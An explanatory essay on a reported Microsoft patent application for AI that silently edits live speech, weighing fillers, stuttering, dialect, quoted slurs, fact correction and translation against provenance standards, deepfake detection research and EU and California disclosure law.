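| Translate | Changed | Usually kept | Partly kept | Usually kept |

### What "um" tells a listener

A reporter might ask a minister, "Did you see the report before the election?" and the minister might answer, "Um, no." If an edit removed the "um", the answer would still be a denial, but viewers might judge it differently.

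Clark and Fox Tree argue in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (2002) that "uh" and "um" are English words with their own meanings. Speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" a longer one. In recorded conversations between British academics, silence followed 61% of the "um"s but only 28% of the "uh"s. On this view, "um" is a comment speakers make on their own performance while they talk about their subject, like "I mean" or "sorry".

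Clark and Fox Tree also review experiments on listeners. In one, speakers seemed less sure of an answer when they said "uh" or "um" before it than when they left an equivalent pause. If the answer was "I don't know", the filler made listeners think the speaker was more likely to know. In another, speakers sounded more relaxed with their fillers than with pauses in the same places. These results apply directly to Microsoft's system because a silent pause is the most practical replacement for "um" in a live feed. After the edit, the minister would probably sound surer of the "no", but perhaps also more tense.

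Other researchers dispute parts of this account. O'Connell and Kowal accept that "uh" and "um" are words but doubt that they announce a delay, because in interviews with Hillary Clinton most of them were not followed by silence. Corley and Stewart doubt that "uh" and "um" are words at all. In their view, listeners are very sensitive to hesitation, but there is little evidence that speakers produce it on purpose. Clark and Fox Tree replied in 2014, in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, that saying "um" takes time and is therefore itself a delay. They also reanalysed the Clinton data and found an average silence of 420 milliseconds after "um" and 340 after "uh". They argue that speakers plan their fillers, because people say "thee-yuh" when "uh" follows "the" and so must have the "uh" ready before they finish "the".

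When the software deletes an "um", it removes information, whether the "um" is a word the speaker said or only a symptom of difficulty. A sceptical listener might value a symptom even more than a word, because the speaker didn't fully control it.

That sign is a poor guide to whether the minister is lying, though viewers might want it for that purpose. Loy, Rohde and Corley (2018), in *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive*, had 24 pairs of people play a treasure-hunting game in which one player could lie about where the treasure was. The guessers treated signs of hesitation as evidence of a lie, but the speakers showed fewer of those signs when they lied. The researchers suggest that liars know what listeners expect and control their speech accordingly. In the *Deceptive deception* experiment, listeners also relied on hesitations, which didn't predict whether a statement was true. Both experiments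 were games with little at stake, but they suggest that removing "um" could sometimes protect an honest speaker from unfair suspicion.

"Um" isn't a reliable sign of an honest mistake either. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* compared 5,918 statements by witnesses with what had happened. The odds that a statement was correct were 29% lower for each hedge, such as "I think" or "maybe", and 16% lower for each pause of more than two seconds. The odds were 10% higher for each "uh" or "hm", though earlier studies had found either the opposite or no clear effect.

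An editor should therefore be more careful with hedges than with "um". If the software treated "I think" as a filler, "I think he had a gun" would become "He had a gun", which is a stronger claim. Long pauses, which Mark reports are also on Microsoft's list, are useful evidence of a speaker's confidence too. In *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, witnesses spoke faster and with shorter pauses when making the statements they were most confident about. Shortening a hesitant witness's pauses would make the witness sound more certain.

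There is still a good case for removing fillers from an ordinary talk. Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely (2023), in *Pardon my disfluency*, note that hesitations and repetitions lowered listeners' opinions of speakers in earlier research. These interruptions affect about six in every hundred words of spontaneous speech, according to *Why Um Helps Auditory Word Recognition*, and radio broadcasters already tend to cut them from interviews. Viewers lose very little if the "um"s disappear from a chemistry lecture. The minister's "um" matters more because viewers are judging the minister as well as the answer.

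### Removing a stutter

If software removes a stutter, the words and the proposition stay the same. Many people who stutter nevertheless object to the idea that they should sound fluent. The British charity STAMMA and more than 70 other organisations signed a declaration on the "right to stutter", which it announced in STAMMA's *WORLD-WIDE CALL FOR 'THE RIGHT TO STUTTER'*. The signatories insist that seeking help to sound fluent is their own choice, and write, "It is not reasonable to expect or insist that we sound fluent." STAMMA's chief executive, Jane Powell, added that no media channel can champion diversity if it doesn't accept the way people who stammer talk. (Stammering is the usual British word for stuttering.)

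The declaration is about attitudes to fluency in general, not editing software. But a filter that a viewer or broadcaster switches on conflicts with it, because the speaker has no say in its use.

Some developers are making similar tools for speakers to use themselves. Scott (2025), of fluencyAI, describes software meant to replace a person's stuttered speech with fluent speech in video calls. In *Steamroller*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a system that does this in real time. They argue that people who stutter are shut out of voice assistants, voice-based identity checks and remote-work tools because developers train speech recognisers mostly on fluent speech. That is a strong argument for giving speakers the option, especially when they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't support letting an audience remove the stutter from somebody who chose to speak with it.

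A hidden edit that removes a stammer might not even improve the speaker's reputation. For *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, Maras, Park and colleagues (2025) worked with STAMMA to interview 26 people who stammer and 41 who don't about a video of a crime. Those who stammer were 89% accurate and the others 87%, not a significant difference. In a separate experiment, mock jurors rated witnesses who stammer as less confident but more likeable and trustworthy. When jurors were given information about stammering, their ratings of likeability and trustworthiness rose further, but their ratings of confidence didn't change. Removing the stammer might therefore make a speaker seem more confident but less likeable and trustworthy.

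Maras and colleagues also note that some people who stammer swap words or say less to avoid stammering. These speakers give up some precision to sound fluent, but they decide when that is worthwhile.

### Dialect and accents

Replacing "y'all" with "everyone" usually keeps the meaning when a speaker is only greeting a crowd, as in the bridge example, but it can change the meaning of other sentences. "Y'all have to pay" is about the people listening, whereas "Everyone has to pay" may also include the speaker and people who aren't there.

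Audiences also learn from dialect where a speaker comes from, or wants to seem to come from. If a senator from Massachusetts starts saying "y'all" at rallies in Texas, some voters will find it friendly and others fake. If an edit changes the word to "everyone", viewers can't form either opinion.

Call centres already face a dispute over software that changes how people sound. Sanas, a California company, sells a program that changes a worker's accent during a call but not the words. In 2025 Teleperformance, one of the world's largest call-centre companies, began using it for workers in India.

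Supporters say that customers understand the workers better, calls are shorter and workers suffer less abuse. Sanas's founders say they got the idea from a friend who faced prejudice over his accent in a call-centre job. Many call centres have long trained workers to change their own accents. Keeping this up takes effort throughout a shift, and the software may spare workers some of it.

Critics reply that the program treats the worker's voice as the problem, rather than the customer's prejudice. A. Aneesh, a sociologist who has studied Indian call centres, objected in 2022 that it helps people avoid dealing with each other as human beings. A worker's consent may not mean much if the employer expects everyone to switch the program on.

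Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends mostly on who can turn the program off. Someone who can do so without risking their job has gained a useful tool. In Microsoft's proposal, the speaker would have less control than a call-centre worker, because the software would choose the edits based on the viewer's profile, and the speaker might never find out.

### A slur that the speaker is quoting

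Suppose a woman tells a public inquiry that her manager called her a racial slur, and she quotes the slur. She is reporting the word and condemning it. Philosophers call this mentioning a word rather than using it.

If the software replaces the slur with "an idiot", her sentence becomes a report of ordinary rudeness. She appears to give false evidence about her manager, and the manager looks less guilty. Replacing the slur with "a racist name" would keep more of the meaning, but the inquiry may need to know which name it was. A bleep would be better for viewers who don't want to hear the slur, because they would still know that she said something the broadcaster wouldn't air.

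A language model can often detect from the sentence that a speaker is quoting. Friendly use of a slur by members of the group it refers to would be harder to detect, because the same word can be an insult from one speaker and a joke from another. A rule based only on the viewer's profile would miss both kinds of use.

Removing plain swearing changes less of what the speaker said. "This damn bridge cost fifty million dollars" and "This bridge cost fifty million dollars" make the same claim about the cost. The child's version loses the speaker's irritation, a loss many parents would accept.

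### Correcting a slip and correcting a falsehood

Clark and Fox Tree quote a radio announcer who gave the temperature as 72 degrees Celsius, apologised and corrected it to 17. The announcer then joked, "Seventy-two would be a little warm." Software that replaced the wrong number would give viewers what the announcer meant, but it would also leave an apology with no mistake before it and a joke that makes no sense.

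A false claim is different because the speaker means it. Suppose a candidate in a debate says, "Crime in this city has doubled, so we need five hundred more police officers," when crime has risen by 10%. The software changes the audio and the candidate's lip movements, and the viewer hears, "Crime in this city has risen by 10%, so we need five hundred more police officers."

The viewer now has the right figure but no longer has evidence that the candidate gave a wrong one. That mistake might have convinced a voter that the candidate was dishonest or badly prepared. The edit also weakens the candidate's argument, since a 10% rise is a much poorer reason for hiring five hundred officers. If the opponent then says, "That's completely false," the opponent will seem to be denying a correct figure, and will look dishonest despite being honest, unless the software edits the reply too.

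An on-screen correction avoids these problems by leaving the error in place. In June 2016 CNN ran a caption reporting Donald Trump's denial that he had said Japan should have nuclear weapons, and added "he did" in brackets. Viewers could see both the denial and the correction, and could check whether CNN was right. If the correction in an edited feed is wrong, viewers won't know to check it because they don't know that anyone made a correction.

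The one advantage of silent correction is that viewers never hear the false figure. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, and some viewers will remember "doubled" and forget the caption. But replacing the figure would give viewers a false belief about what the candidate said, which in an election may well matter more than a false belief about crime.

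### Translation

A translator replaces every word but tries to keep the meaning, and people readily accept this. When an English-language newspaper reports that the French president "said that" taxes would rise, readers understand that the president said it in French. Matching the voice and lips to the translation makes it more pleasant to watch, but a viewer who didn't know the video had been edited might conclude that the president speaks fluent English.

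Idioms are a familiar difficulty in translation. "Bite the bullet", which is on Microsoft's list of colloquial terms, makes little sense translated word for word into French, so a good translator might use "serrer les dents" ("grit one's teeth"). Current systems handle common idioms but have more trouble when the speaker plays on one, for instance by telling workers at an ammunition factory to bite the bullet because they have plenty. A translator probably can't keep both the advice and the joke.

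Ambiguity causes more serious trouble, because another language may force the translator to choose one meaning. In 1967, UN Security Council Resolution 242 called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has no "the" before "territories", which leaves open whether the Council meant all of them. The French text has "des territoires occupés", which most naturally means "from *the* occupied territories". Governments and lawyers have argued over the difference ever since. Diplomats had plenty of time to choose those words, but a live system would have to settle a similar question in a few seconds.

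Translating the English "you" into French causes a similar but smaller problem. The translation must use either the familiar "tu" or the formal "vous", so the speaker may seem friendlier or colder than they were.

### The Panorama edit of Trump's speech

Cutting alone can change what a speaker appears to claim. On 28 October 2024, about a week before the US presidential election, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast the documentary *Trump: A Second Chance?* It included a 12-second clip of the speech Trump gave on 6 January 2021, shortly before his supporters attacked the US Capitol. Klasfeld (2026) explains in *BBC calls its portrayal of Trump’s Jan. 6 speech ‘accurate’* that the programme's makers joined his call to walk to the Capitol with his words "fight like hell".

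Trump spoke the two passages more than 50 minutes apart in a speech that lasted about 70 minutes. After the first, he told the crowd that they would cheer on members of Congress, but the clip left this out. The words, voice and lip movements were all Trump's, but the edit combined the passages into a single call to go to the Capitol and fight, which he hadn't made in that form.

The edit became a scandal in November 2025, after a newspaper published a leaked memo by a former adviser to the BBC. The BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November. Four days later the BBC apologised. According to The Dispute Index's *Trump says the BBC's January 6 edit defamed him* (2026), the BBC accepted that the edit had unintentionally given the mistaken impression of a direct call for violent action, but denied defaming Trump.

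Trump sued in a Florida federal court that December, seeking $10 billion. In August 2026 the BBC asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that it had blocked the programme from viewers in the United States. Trump alleges that people in Florida watched it anyway. On 1 December 2026 the BBC also told the court that any implications of the clip "are true or substantially true" because his speech helped to incite the attack. The judge has postponed the trial, and the two sides have until 15 February 2027 to file their main pre-trial motions.

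The BBC's new defence may succeed in court, since Trump has to prove that the clip was materially false. But Trump could have helped to incite the attack without making the statement in the clip. The programme's makers didn't need to join the two passages to argue that he did. The edited debate has the same flaw, because the 10% figure is true but the candidate didn't give it.

### A rule of thumb

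An edit is probably harmless if the speaker would accept the result as what they meant, and if a viewer who later heard the original would not change their mind about the subject or the speaker. Removing "um" from a chemistry lecture meets both conditions. Removing a stutter without asking fails the first if the speaker objects. Correcting the candidate's crime figure fails the second, even if the candidate would be delighted with the change.

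The rule fails when small edits add up. Removing one "um" from an hour-long interview wouldn't change anyone's opinion of a minister, but removing all two hundred could make a badly prepared one seem to know the subject well. Software that checked each word separately would allow all of these edits.

It also fails when the speaker is talking about a word that is normally disposable. If Clark said in a lecture on fillers, "English speakers use 'um' to announce a delay," a filter for "um" would delete the word the lecture was about.

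An edit is hardest to judge when nobody can yet know which details will matter. The minister's "um" may seem trivial on the night of the interview. But if an inquiry finds a year later that the minister had read the report, people may want to know whether the minister hesitated before denying it.

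## Keeping the original and telling the viewer

Microsoft's application provides for an unaltered recording, which it calls "ground truth". An inquiry would need such a recording to establish whether a minister said "um". News reports disagree about how much this provision covers, and some overstate it by presenting it as a protection against misuse.

### How far the ground-truth provision reaches

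Patentlyze ends a paragraph about translation by mentioning the dependent claim that keeps the original, but doesn't say which claim it depends on. TechSpot states that the translator keeps the original, "unlike the first claim".

Other reports leave out this limit. *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts* (2026), on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, presents the unedited recordings as Microsoft's answer to "possible misuse and confusion". 环球网 similarly describes them as a response to the risk of tampering. Both articles credit Futurism, so they are not independent evidence. Mark also describes a separate "ground truth" record without tying it to a claim.

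All these accounts can be accurate if the description discusses keeping originals in general and only one dependent claim requires it. This is the most likely explanation, since descriptions are usually much broader than claims. TechSpot still overstates the provision slightly, because if the requirement is in a dependent claim, a system could fall under the independent translation claim without keeping the original.

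A patent claim also doesn't oblige Microsoft or anyone else to store a recording. It could even encourage deletion. If Microsoft added the ground-truth condition to claim 1 to get the patent approved, a competitor could avoid infringing that claim by deleting the original.

None of the reports gives a storage period for the original recording or explains who could play it. Only 环球网 mentions where it would be stored, writing that the device keeps it, though "device" may just be a loose term for the system. The location matters because if the only copy is on the viewer's phone, the speaker can't use it to prove what they said, and the viewer can delete it to free up space.

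Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle to keeping the original. A high-definition stream at 5 megabits a second takes up 2.25 gigabytes an hour. A phone could use much less space by keeping only the pieces it replaced. Two hundred one-second edits would take up 125 megabytes, about as much as a few dozen photos. For most public events, the broadcaster will have an unedited recording anyway.

### Why an archive is not enough

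Keeping the original recording helps only people who have a reason to look for it. The full recording of Trump's speech was public when *Panorama* broadcast its edited clip, but the edit didn't become a scandal for more than a year. That clip went out to a national audience, and an edit made for one viewer would have far fewer people to notice it.

Viewers therefore also need a notice that the broadcast was edited, and anyone who later receives a clip without that notice needs a way to check where it came from. The application, as reported, provides only the archive, which is optional.

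| Safeguard | Who benefits | In Microsoft's application, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the original | People who already suspect an edit and can get access | In one dependent claim |
| Telling the viewer | People watching the edited feed | Not in claim 1, according to TechSpot |
| A way to verify a clip later | Anyone who receives a copy | Not reported |

TechSpot observes that the first claim doesn't specify whether users would learn which edits the system made, or why. This omission doesn't prove that Microsoft would hide the edits, because applicants usually leave such details out to keep a claim broad, and a product could include notices that aren't in the application.

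Notices would be easy to add because the software already has the AI agent's list of edits and could show it to the viewer. A small symbol could appear during each altered word, and tapping it could play the original. Captions could show the spoken word beside its replacement.

A single label such as "AI-enhanced broadcast" would be much less useful. From it, a voter watching the edited debate in the previous section would learn that something had changed, but not that the candidate had said "doubled". If only the important edits were marked with a symbol, viewers might assume that the remaining words were untouched. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. When some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe false headlines without one.

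### How a provenance record works

The main technical standard for checking a clip later comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft founded with Adobe, the BBC, Intel and others in 2021. Its provenance records, which companies market as Content Credentials, are stored in the media file itself.

Suppose a broadcaster records the speech about the bridge. Its software runs the video through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of numbers called a hash. Changing even a single bit of the video produces a completely different hash. The software then writes a record containing the hash, details such as the time and the equipment, and a list of actions, which here has only one entry, that a camera captured the footage.

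Next the broadcaster signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. In simplified form:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the record)

Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An organisation that has checked the broadcaster's identity issues a certificate linking that key to the broadcaster. A viewer's software recalculates the hash of the video, compares it with the one in the record, and then checks the signature and the certificate. If the hashes match and the signature and certificate are valid, the video hasn't changed since the broadcaster signed it.

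When an editing program replaces "y'all" with "everyone", the old hash no longer matches the file. A program that follows the standard makes a new record with a new hash, adds the edit to the list of actions and includes the earlier record as the source. It can also mark the edit as made by AI and give the time range it affected. Someone who opens the file later can trace this history back to the camera.

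The record shows who signed the video and what they declared, but not whether they declared every edit or whether the speaker told the truth. A dishonest editor can also remove the record, and a missing record proves very little because most video on the internet has never had one.

Even honest websites often lose these records. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube gave any indication that the video was artificial, and users had to open the description to see it. The test used a single video and some platforms may have improved since, but it shows that a good standard achieves little if platforms ignore it.

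### Signing a live stream

The method above needs a finished file, because the software can't hash a speech that is still going on. When a service sends a recorded film in pieces, the software can hash every piece beforehand and sign a combined value. It can't do this for a live broadcast, because the later pieces don't exist yet.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added support for live video. A live stream travels over the internet in segments, usually a few seconds long, so the broadcaster can sign each one as it finishes. The broadcaster can either put a full record in each segment or first send a signed record that introduces a temporary key, then use that key to add a short signature to each segment. The segments are also numbered so that the viewer's software can detect if someone has removed or reordered any.

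This would work well for the broadcaster's original feed but is harder for the altered version, particularly if a phone makes the edits. Changing a segment invalidates the broadcaster's signature, so the phone has to sign the new segment itself. It needs its own private key to do that, and the phone's owner may try to extract the key or trick the phone into signing something false.

In 2025, a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera could combine an unsigned image with a new exposure and sign the result as if the camera had captured it. This didn't require breaking the cryptography, because the camera itself signed the combined image. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

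More simply, the phone could leave the broadcaster's signed feed unchanged and store the edits separately, as instructions for playback. The viewer could switch the edits off at any time, and anyone the viewer sent the stream to would get the original. But this wouldn't help if the viewer shared a recording of the edited version.

### Filming the screen

If a viewer watches the edited speech on a tablet and films it with a phone, the new video doesn't contain the provenance record, because the record is in the tablet's file, not in the picture on the screen. Screen recordings made on the tablet itself usually lack it too.

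If a phone's camera adds provenance records, its video of a tablet playing a speech may get a valid record stating when a camera captured it. The record is accurate, but someone who sees only the speech could take it as evidence that the speaker said those words. Some cameras measure distance and could detect the flat screen, though many can't.

An invisible watermark can survive better than a record attached to the video. The editing software makes tiny changes throughout the picture or sound that people don't notice but a detector can read. The watermark can carry an identifier, which lets a checker find the record in an online database if the attached copy is missing. Heavy compression, cropping or deliberate attack can still destroy the watermark. Very short edits are also difficult to watermark, because a quarter of a second of speech has little room for hidden data, so it would be better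 to mark the whole altered stream.

Fingerprinting is another way to find a lost record. Software compares a rough summary of the clip with summaries of known videos. The summary has to tolerate small changes, such as those made when a website compresses the video. A one-word edit is also a small change, so the edited bridge speech would probably match the broadcaster's original, and a careless checker might then display the original's record beside the altered clip. Fingerprinting is useful for finding the original, as long as somebody then compares the two word by word.

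### What Microsoft recommends to others

In July 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the US Congress to require companies that provide AI systems to label synthetic content with the best available provenance tools. Nine months later Microsoft filed the application for hidden edits to live speech. The two are compatible, since an edit that viewers don't notice can still carry a provenance record. But going by the reports, Microsoft didn't include such a record in its claims.

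In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan, Jenks and colleagues at Microsoft evaluated provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints, alone and in combination, against different kinds of failure and attack. They got the most reliable results by linking a signed record to a watermark, so that the record can be recovered through the watermark if someone strips it out. They have less confidence in records signed on consumers' own devices, and recommend protecting the signing keys in secure parts of the hardware. This is a problem for the patent application, in which phones and AR glasses do the editing.

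They also warn about what they call reversal attacks, which make real media seem fake or fake media seem real. For example, an attacker might use AI to make a trivial change to a genuine video of a politician. A website then correctly labels the video as altered by AI, and the audience dismisses all of it.

Microsoft's system could cause the same confusion without an attacker. If it removes one "um" from a minister's confession and labels the video "altered by AI", the minister can cite the label to deny the whole confession. A detailed list of edits would largely prevent this by identifying the altered half-second, which is another reason to prefer it to a general label.

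### Finding a changed word without a record

When a clip has no record or watermark, a checker has to look for traces of the edit itself. Zhixi Cai, Ghosh and colleagues built a dataset for almost exactly this problem, *AV-Deepfake1M*, published in 2023. They started with real videos of people speaking and had ChatGPT replace, insert or delete a few words in the transcripts. Other models then generated the new words in the speaker's voice and redrew the lips to match. In some clips the researchers altered only the sound or only the picture. The dataset contains more than a million videos of about 2,000 people, with most of each fake clip left untouched.

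A detector for such clips has to find the altered stretch as well as decide whether there is one. Researchers score its guess by the overlap with the true stretch:

IoU = time in both stretches / time covered by either

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose the altered word runs from 1.32 to 1.58 seconds and the detector marks 1.20 to 1.60. The two intervals overlap for 0.26 seconds and together cover 0.40, so the IoU is 0.65. If the detector marks 1.00 to 1.60 instead, the IoU falls to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5.

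The best detector Cai and colleagues tested had an average precision of about 99% on an older dataset at that threshold, but only 52% on theirs. On their dataset, it fell to 28% at a stricter threshold of 0.75. Average precision combines how many of the altered stretches a detector finds with how many of its guesses are right.

People did far worse at finding the edit. Viewers in the researchers' study correctly classified about 69% of clips as real or fake, but their average precision in locating the altered stretch was about 2%. Those viewers were looking for edits, so somebody casually watching a live concert would presumably notice fewer, although they might know the singer's voice better than the participants knew the voices of the strangers in the clips.

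The successor dataset, *AV-Deepfake1M++* (2025), has about two million clips, a wider range of generation methods, and added disturbances such as noise and compression. It was used for a competition in 2025. *KLASSify to Verify* (2025), by Kukanov and Ng, describes one of the competing detectors. It reached an AUC of 92.8%, which means that it would rate a random fake clip as more suspicious than a random real one about 93% of the time. Its average IoU for locating the edit, using only the sound, was 0.35. A team from the voice-security company Pindrop located edits more accurately and came first in that task on one of the competition's test sets.

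Detectors are therefore much better at flagging a suspicious clip than at identifying the altered word. For Microsoft's system, identifying the word matters more. If many people watched lightly edited broadcasts, a clip would often test positive because of a missing "um", and a checker still wouldn't know whether anyone had changed a crime figure.

False alarms are a further difficulty. Take 1,000 clips, ten of which contain an edit, and a detector that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags about 59 clips, and 50 of them are genuine. (The rates are invented, but few detectors in ordinary use would do much better.)

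Laboratory tests also tend to overstate how well detectors work, because the test clips often come from the same generators as the training clips. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes circulating online. Compared with earlier tests, open-source detectors' AUC, a measure of how well they separate real clips from fakes, fell by 50% on the videos and 48% on the audio. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. An unaltered recording is a far better check than any of these programs, because a person can play both versions and hear the difference.

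### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure of some AI-altered media since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but kept that date for most of Article 50. Companies with generative systems already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks the article requires. A new product would not have qualified for this extension, which has now ended.

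The article requires a provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, to make sure that software can detect the system's output as artificially generated or manipulated. A deployer, the person or organisation using the system, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The notice must be clear and reach people by the time they first see or hear the content. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

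Under the Act, a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated sound or imagery that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. Footage in which the candidate who said "doubled" seems to say "10%" plainly fits. Removing an "um" is a less clear case. A literal reading covers it, because the viewer wrongly takes the edited sentence as authentic, but a regulator is unlikely to make it a priority.

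The provider's duty has an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the material or its meaning. Microsoft could reasonably rely on this exception for removing filler words and background noise, but it would have a much weaker case for correcting facts. Translation keeps most of the meaning, but it replaces the entire voice track and redraws the mouth, which is hard to call an insubstantial change.

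Deployers have exceptions too. When a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, they need only disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The law also exempts certain uses by the police. Neither exception would cover an ordinary news broadcast.

Who counts as the deployer depends on who runs the edit:

| Who runs the edit | Must the output carry a machine-readable mark? | Who must tell the viewer about a deepfake? |
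|---|---|---|
| A broadcaster, for its audience | Yes, unless the editing exception applies | The broadcaster |
| Microsoft, through its own online service | Yes, unless the editing exception applies | Arguably Microsoft |
| A viewer, on their own phone for private use | Yes, unless the editing exception applies | Probably nobody |

The last row follows from the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. This exclusion makes sense if the viewer chose the edits, since people don't need a legal notice of their own decisions, but much less sense if the phone came with the feature switched on and built the profile by itself. A court might then decide that Microsoft or the broadcaster was in charge of the system, but the Act's text doesn't settle the point.

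The machine-readable mark is meant for software, so the viewer would see nothing unless the phone's video player read the mark and displayed a notice. The mark would be useful mainly if the viewer saved the clip and passed it on.

The European Commission has also worked on a voluntary code of practice for Article 50. For live deepfake video, the first draft, from December 2025, proposed a disclaimer at the start and, where feasible, an icon that stays on the screen throughout. These labels would suit a translated speech, but they would not show viewers which word had changed in a lightly edited one.

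### California's transparency law

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, after the state legislature delayed it by seven months. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems are available in the state and have more than a million monthly users. The images, video and audio these systems generate must carry a hidden mark that identifies the company, the system and the time. Each company must also offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether its system made or altered a file.

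That tool nearly provides the missing means of verification, but only for clips from one company's system. The law does less to ensure that viewers are told. The company must offer its users a visible label, but they don't have to use it. A broadcaster using Microsoft's software could therefore decline the label and leave its audience with only the hidden mark.

The Act may not cover some broadcasts. It exempts products that provide only television, streaming, films or games not made by users. A television company's own app might qualify, but a general video-call program such as Teams would not.

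From January 2027, large online platforms will have to check uploaded files for provenance data and let users inspect it. They will also not be allowed to knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. This should reduce the loss of provenance data that *The Washington Post* found, but a viewer who films the screen will still create a file without the original data unless a watermark survives.

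## The reaction in November 2026 and the arguments behind it

The application was published on a Thursday, and Patentlyze wrote about it the next day. Over the following three weeks, the story reached readers in the United States, China, Morocco, Britain, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Poland, mostly through journalists retelling each other's reports.

### How the story spread

The story later spread to Ukrainian- and Polish-language sites. InternetUA's *Microsoft запатентувала штучний інтелект, який зможе змінювати промову людей* (2026) reprinted a Ukrainian retelling of Patentlyze's article. PurePC.pl's *Powiedział jedno, usłyszałeś drugie. Microsoft opisuje AI, która zmienia wypowiedzi podczas transmisji* (2026) opens its headline with "He said one thing, you heard another". Benchmark.pl's *Microsoft chce opatentować AI do zmiany słów na żywo* (2026) credited Poland's national news agency, PAP.

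| Date | Report | Source it credits or links |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Patentlyze | The application |
| 1 November | Harrison Dupré, Futurism | Patentlyze and the application |
| 2 November | 环球网 (Huanqiu) | Futurism |
| 4 November | El Khyat, La Nouvelle Tribune | None named |
| 5 November | InternetUA | ZN.UA, retelling Patentlyze |
| 7 November | TechSpot | Patentlyze |
| 7 November | *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts*, bdnews24 | Futurism |
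| 11 November | Benchmark.pl | PAP |
| 22 November | Mark, Investment Watch Blog | Justia's copy and two technology sites |

Patentlyze clearly worked from the application, and so did Harrison Dupré, who quotes phrases such as "coined terms" that aren't in Patentlyze's article. Mark lists details that the other reports lack, so he or one of his sources probably read the application too. Most of the other reports added opinions and sometimes mistakes. InternetUA gives the application's publication date as 30 October, which is the date of Patentlyze's article. Patentlyze suggested that viewers might watch "a meeting" in another language, which the Ukrainian version mistranslated as "мітинги" (political rallies). Benchmark.pl wrote in its headline that the AI "will also correct factual errors", but Patentlyze mentions this only as a possibility.

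Microsoft had made no public comment by 2 November, according to 环球网, and no later statement had been reported by early December. TechSpot writes that Microsoft "says" the patent is only for cleaning up and translating broadcasts, but it seems to be paraphrasing the application. The objections came from journalists. TechSpot, El Khyat and Mark quote no lawyer, broadcaster or engineer, and 环球网 attributes the concerns it reports to unnamed outsiders. Public reaction was fairly small, at least on TechSpot, where the article drew 14 comments.

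The objections may still be right, but these reports name no experts and nobody in them worked the arguments out in detail, so the premises below are reconstructions.

### What viewers could gain

El Khyat imagines watching an online lecture given in English in which the speaker appears to speak fluent French or Arabic. Subtitles already make such a lecture accessible, but they draw viewers' eyes away from the speaker and the slides, and young children and many people with poor sight can't read them. A translated voice solves those problems, but the speaker's lip movements don't match it.

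That mismatch can affect what people hear. In 1976 the psychologists Harry McGurk and John MacDonald played the syllable "ba" over film of a person saying "ga", and most adults heard "da". Earlier experiments found that listeners in a noisy room understand much more if they can see the speaker's face. Matching the lips to a translation could therefore make it easier to follow as well as nicer to watch. But researchers mostly score lip models on synchronization and picture quality, so it's unclear how much redrawn lips would help viewers understand.

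Plainer wording would help some people who already speak the language. Someone learning English may know every word in "bite the bullet" and still not understand it, but would easily understand "accept something unpleasant". Parents could let a child watch a live awards show without worrying that a presenter might swear. A viewer who finds speech with long pauses hard to follow could have the pauses shortened.

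These benefits are real, but few depend on hiding the edit. A person who asked for a French translation will not mind a symbol that marks it as one. Hiding the edit matters most for small cosmetic changes, which viewers need least, because a symbol at every missing "um" could be more distracting than the "um" itself.

### What the system would add for fraudsters

The standfirst of Harrison Dupré's article states the abuse objection bluntly: "There's simply no way something like this wouldn't get abused almost immediately." This prediction depends on only the first two premises below, but using it as a reason not to build the system also requires the third.

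1. The system can make real people appear to say things they did not say, without viewers noticing.
2. People who want to deceive others would be able to use it.
3. It would let them do harm that they cannot already do with other tools.

Microsoft could weaken the first premise by restricting the edits. A product that only removed fillers and swear words on a fixed list would be of little use to someone who wanted to deceive viewers. But the application also covers replacements found by internet search, so Microsoft would have to choose this restriction, since the invention doesn't require it.

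On the second, Microsoft could keep the software on its own servers and refuse suspicious requests. It withheld its talking-face model VASA-1 altogether. Misuse would be harder to prevent if the software ran on phones, as Patentlyze reports it could, because determined users can take apart a program on their own device. A patent wouldn't stop fraudsters either, because they would use the technology without a licence.

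The third premise is the weakest. TechSpot itself notes that live face-swapping is already popular with scammers, though it concludes that changing live speech could take fraud "to new levels". In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore sent about $499,000 to fraudsters after a Zoom call with deepfakes of the company's executives. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money. That summer, someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to foreign ministers. The FBI counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in its report on internet crime in 2025, published in April 2026. Losses came to about $890 million, roughly 4% of all reported losses. These figures include fake text, pictures and recorded voices, so they don't show how much live video contributed. They also leave out the many victims who never report a fraud.

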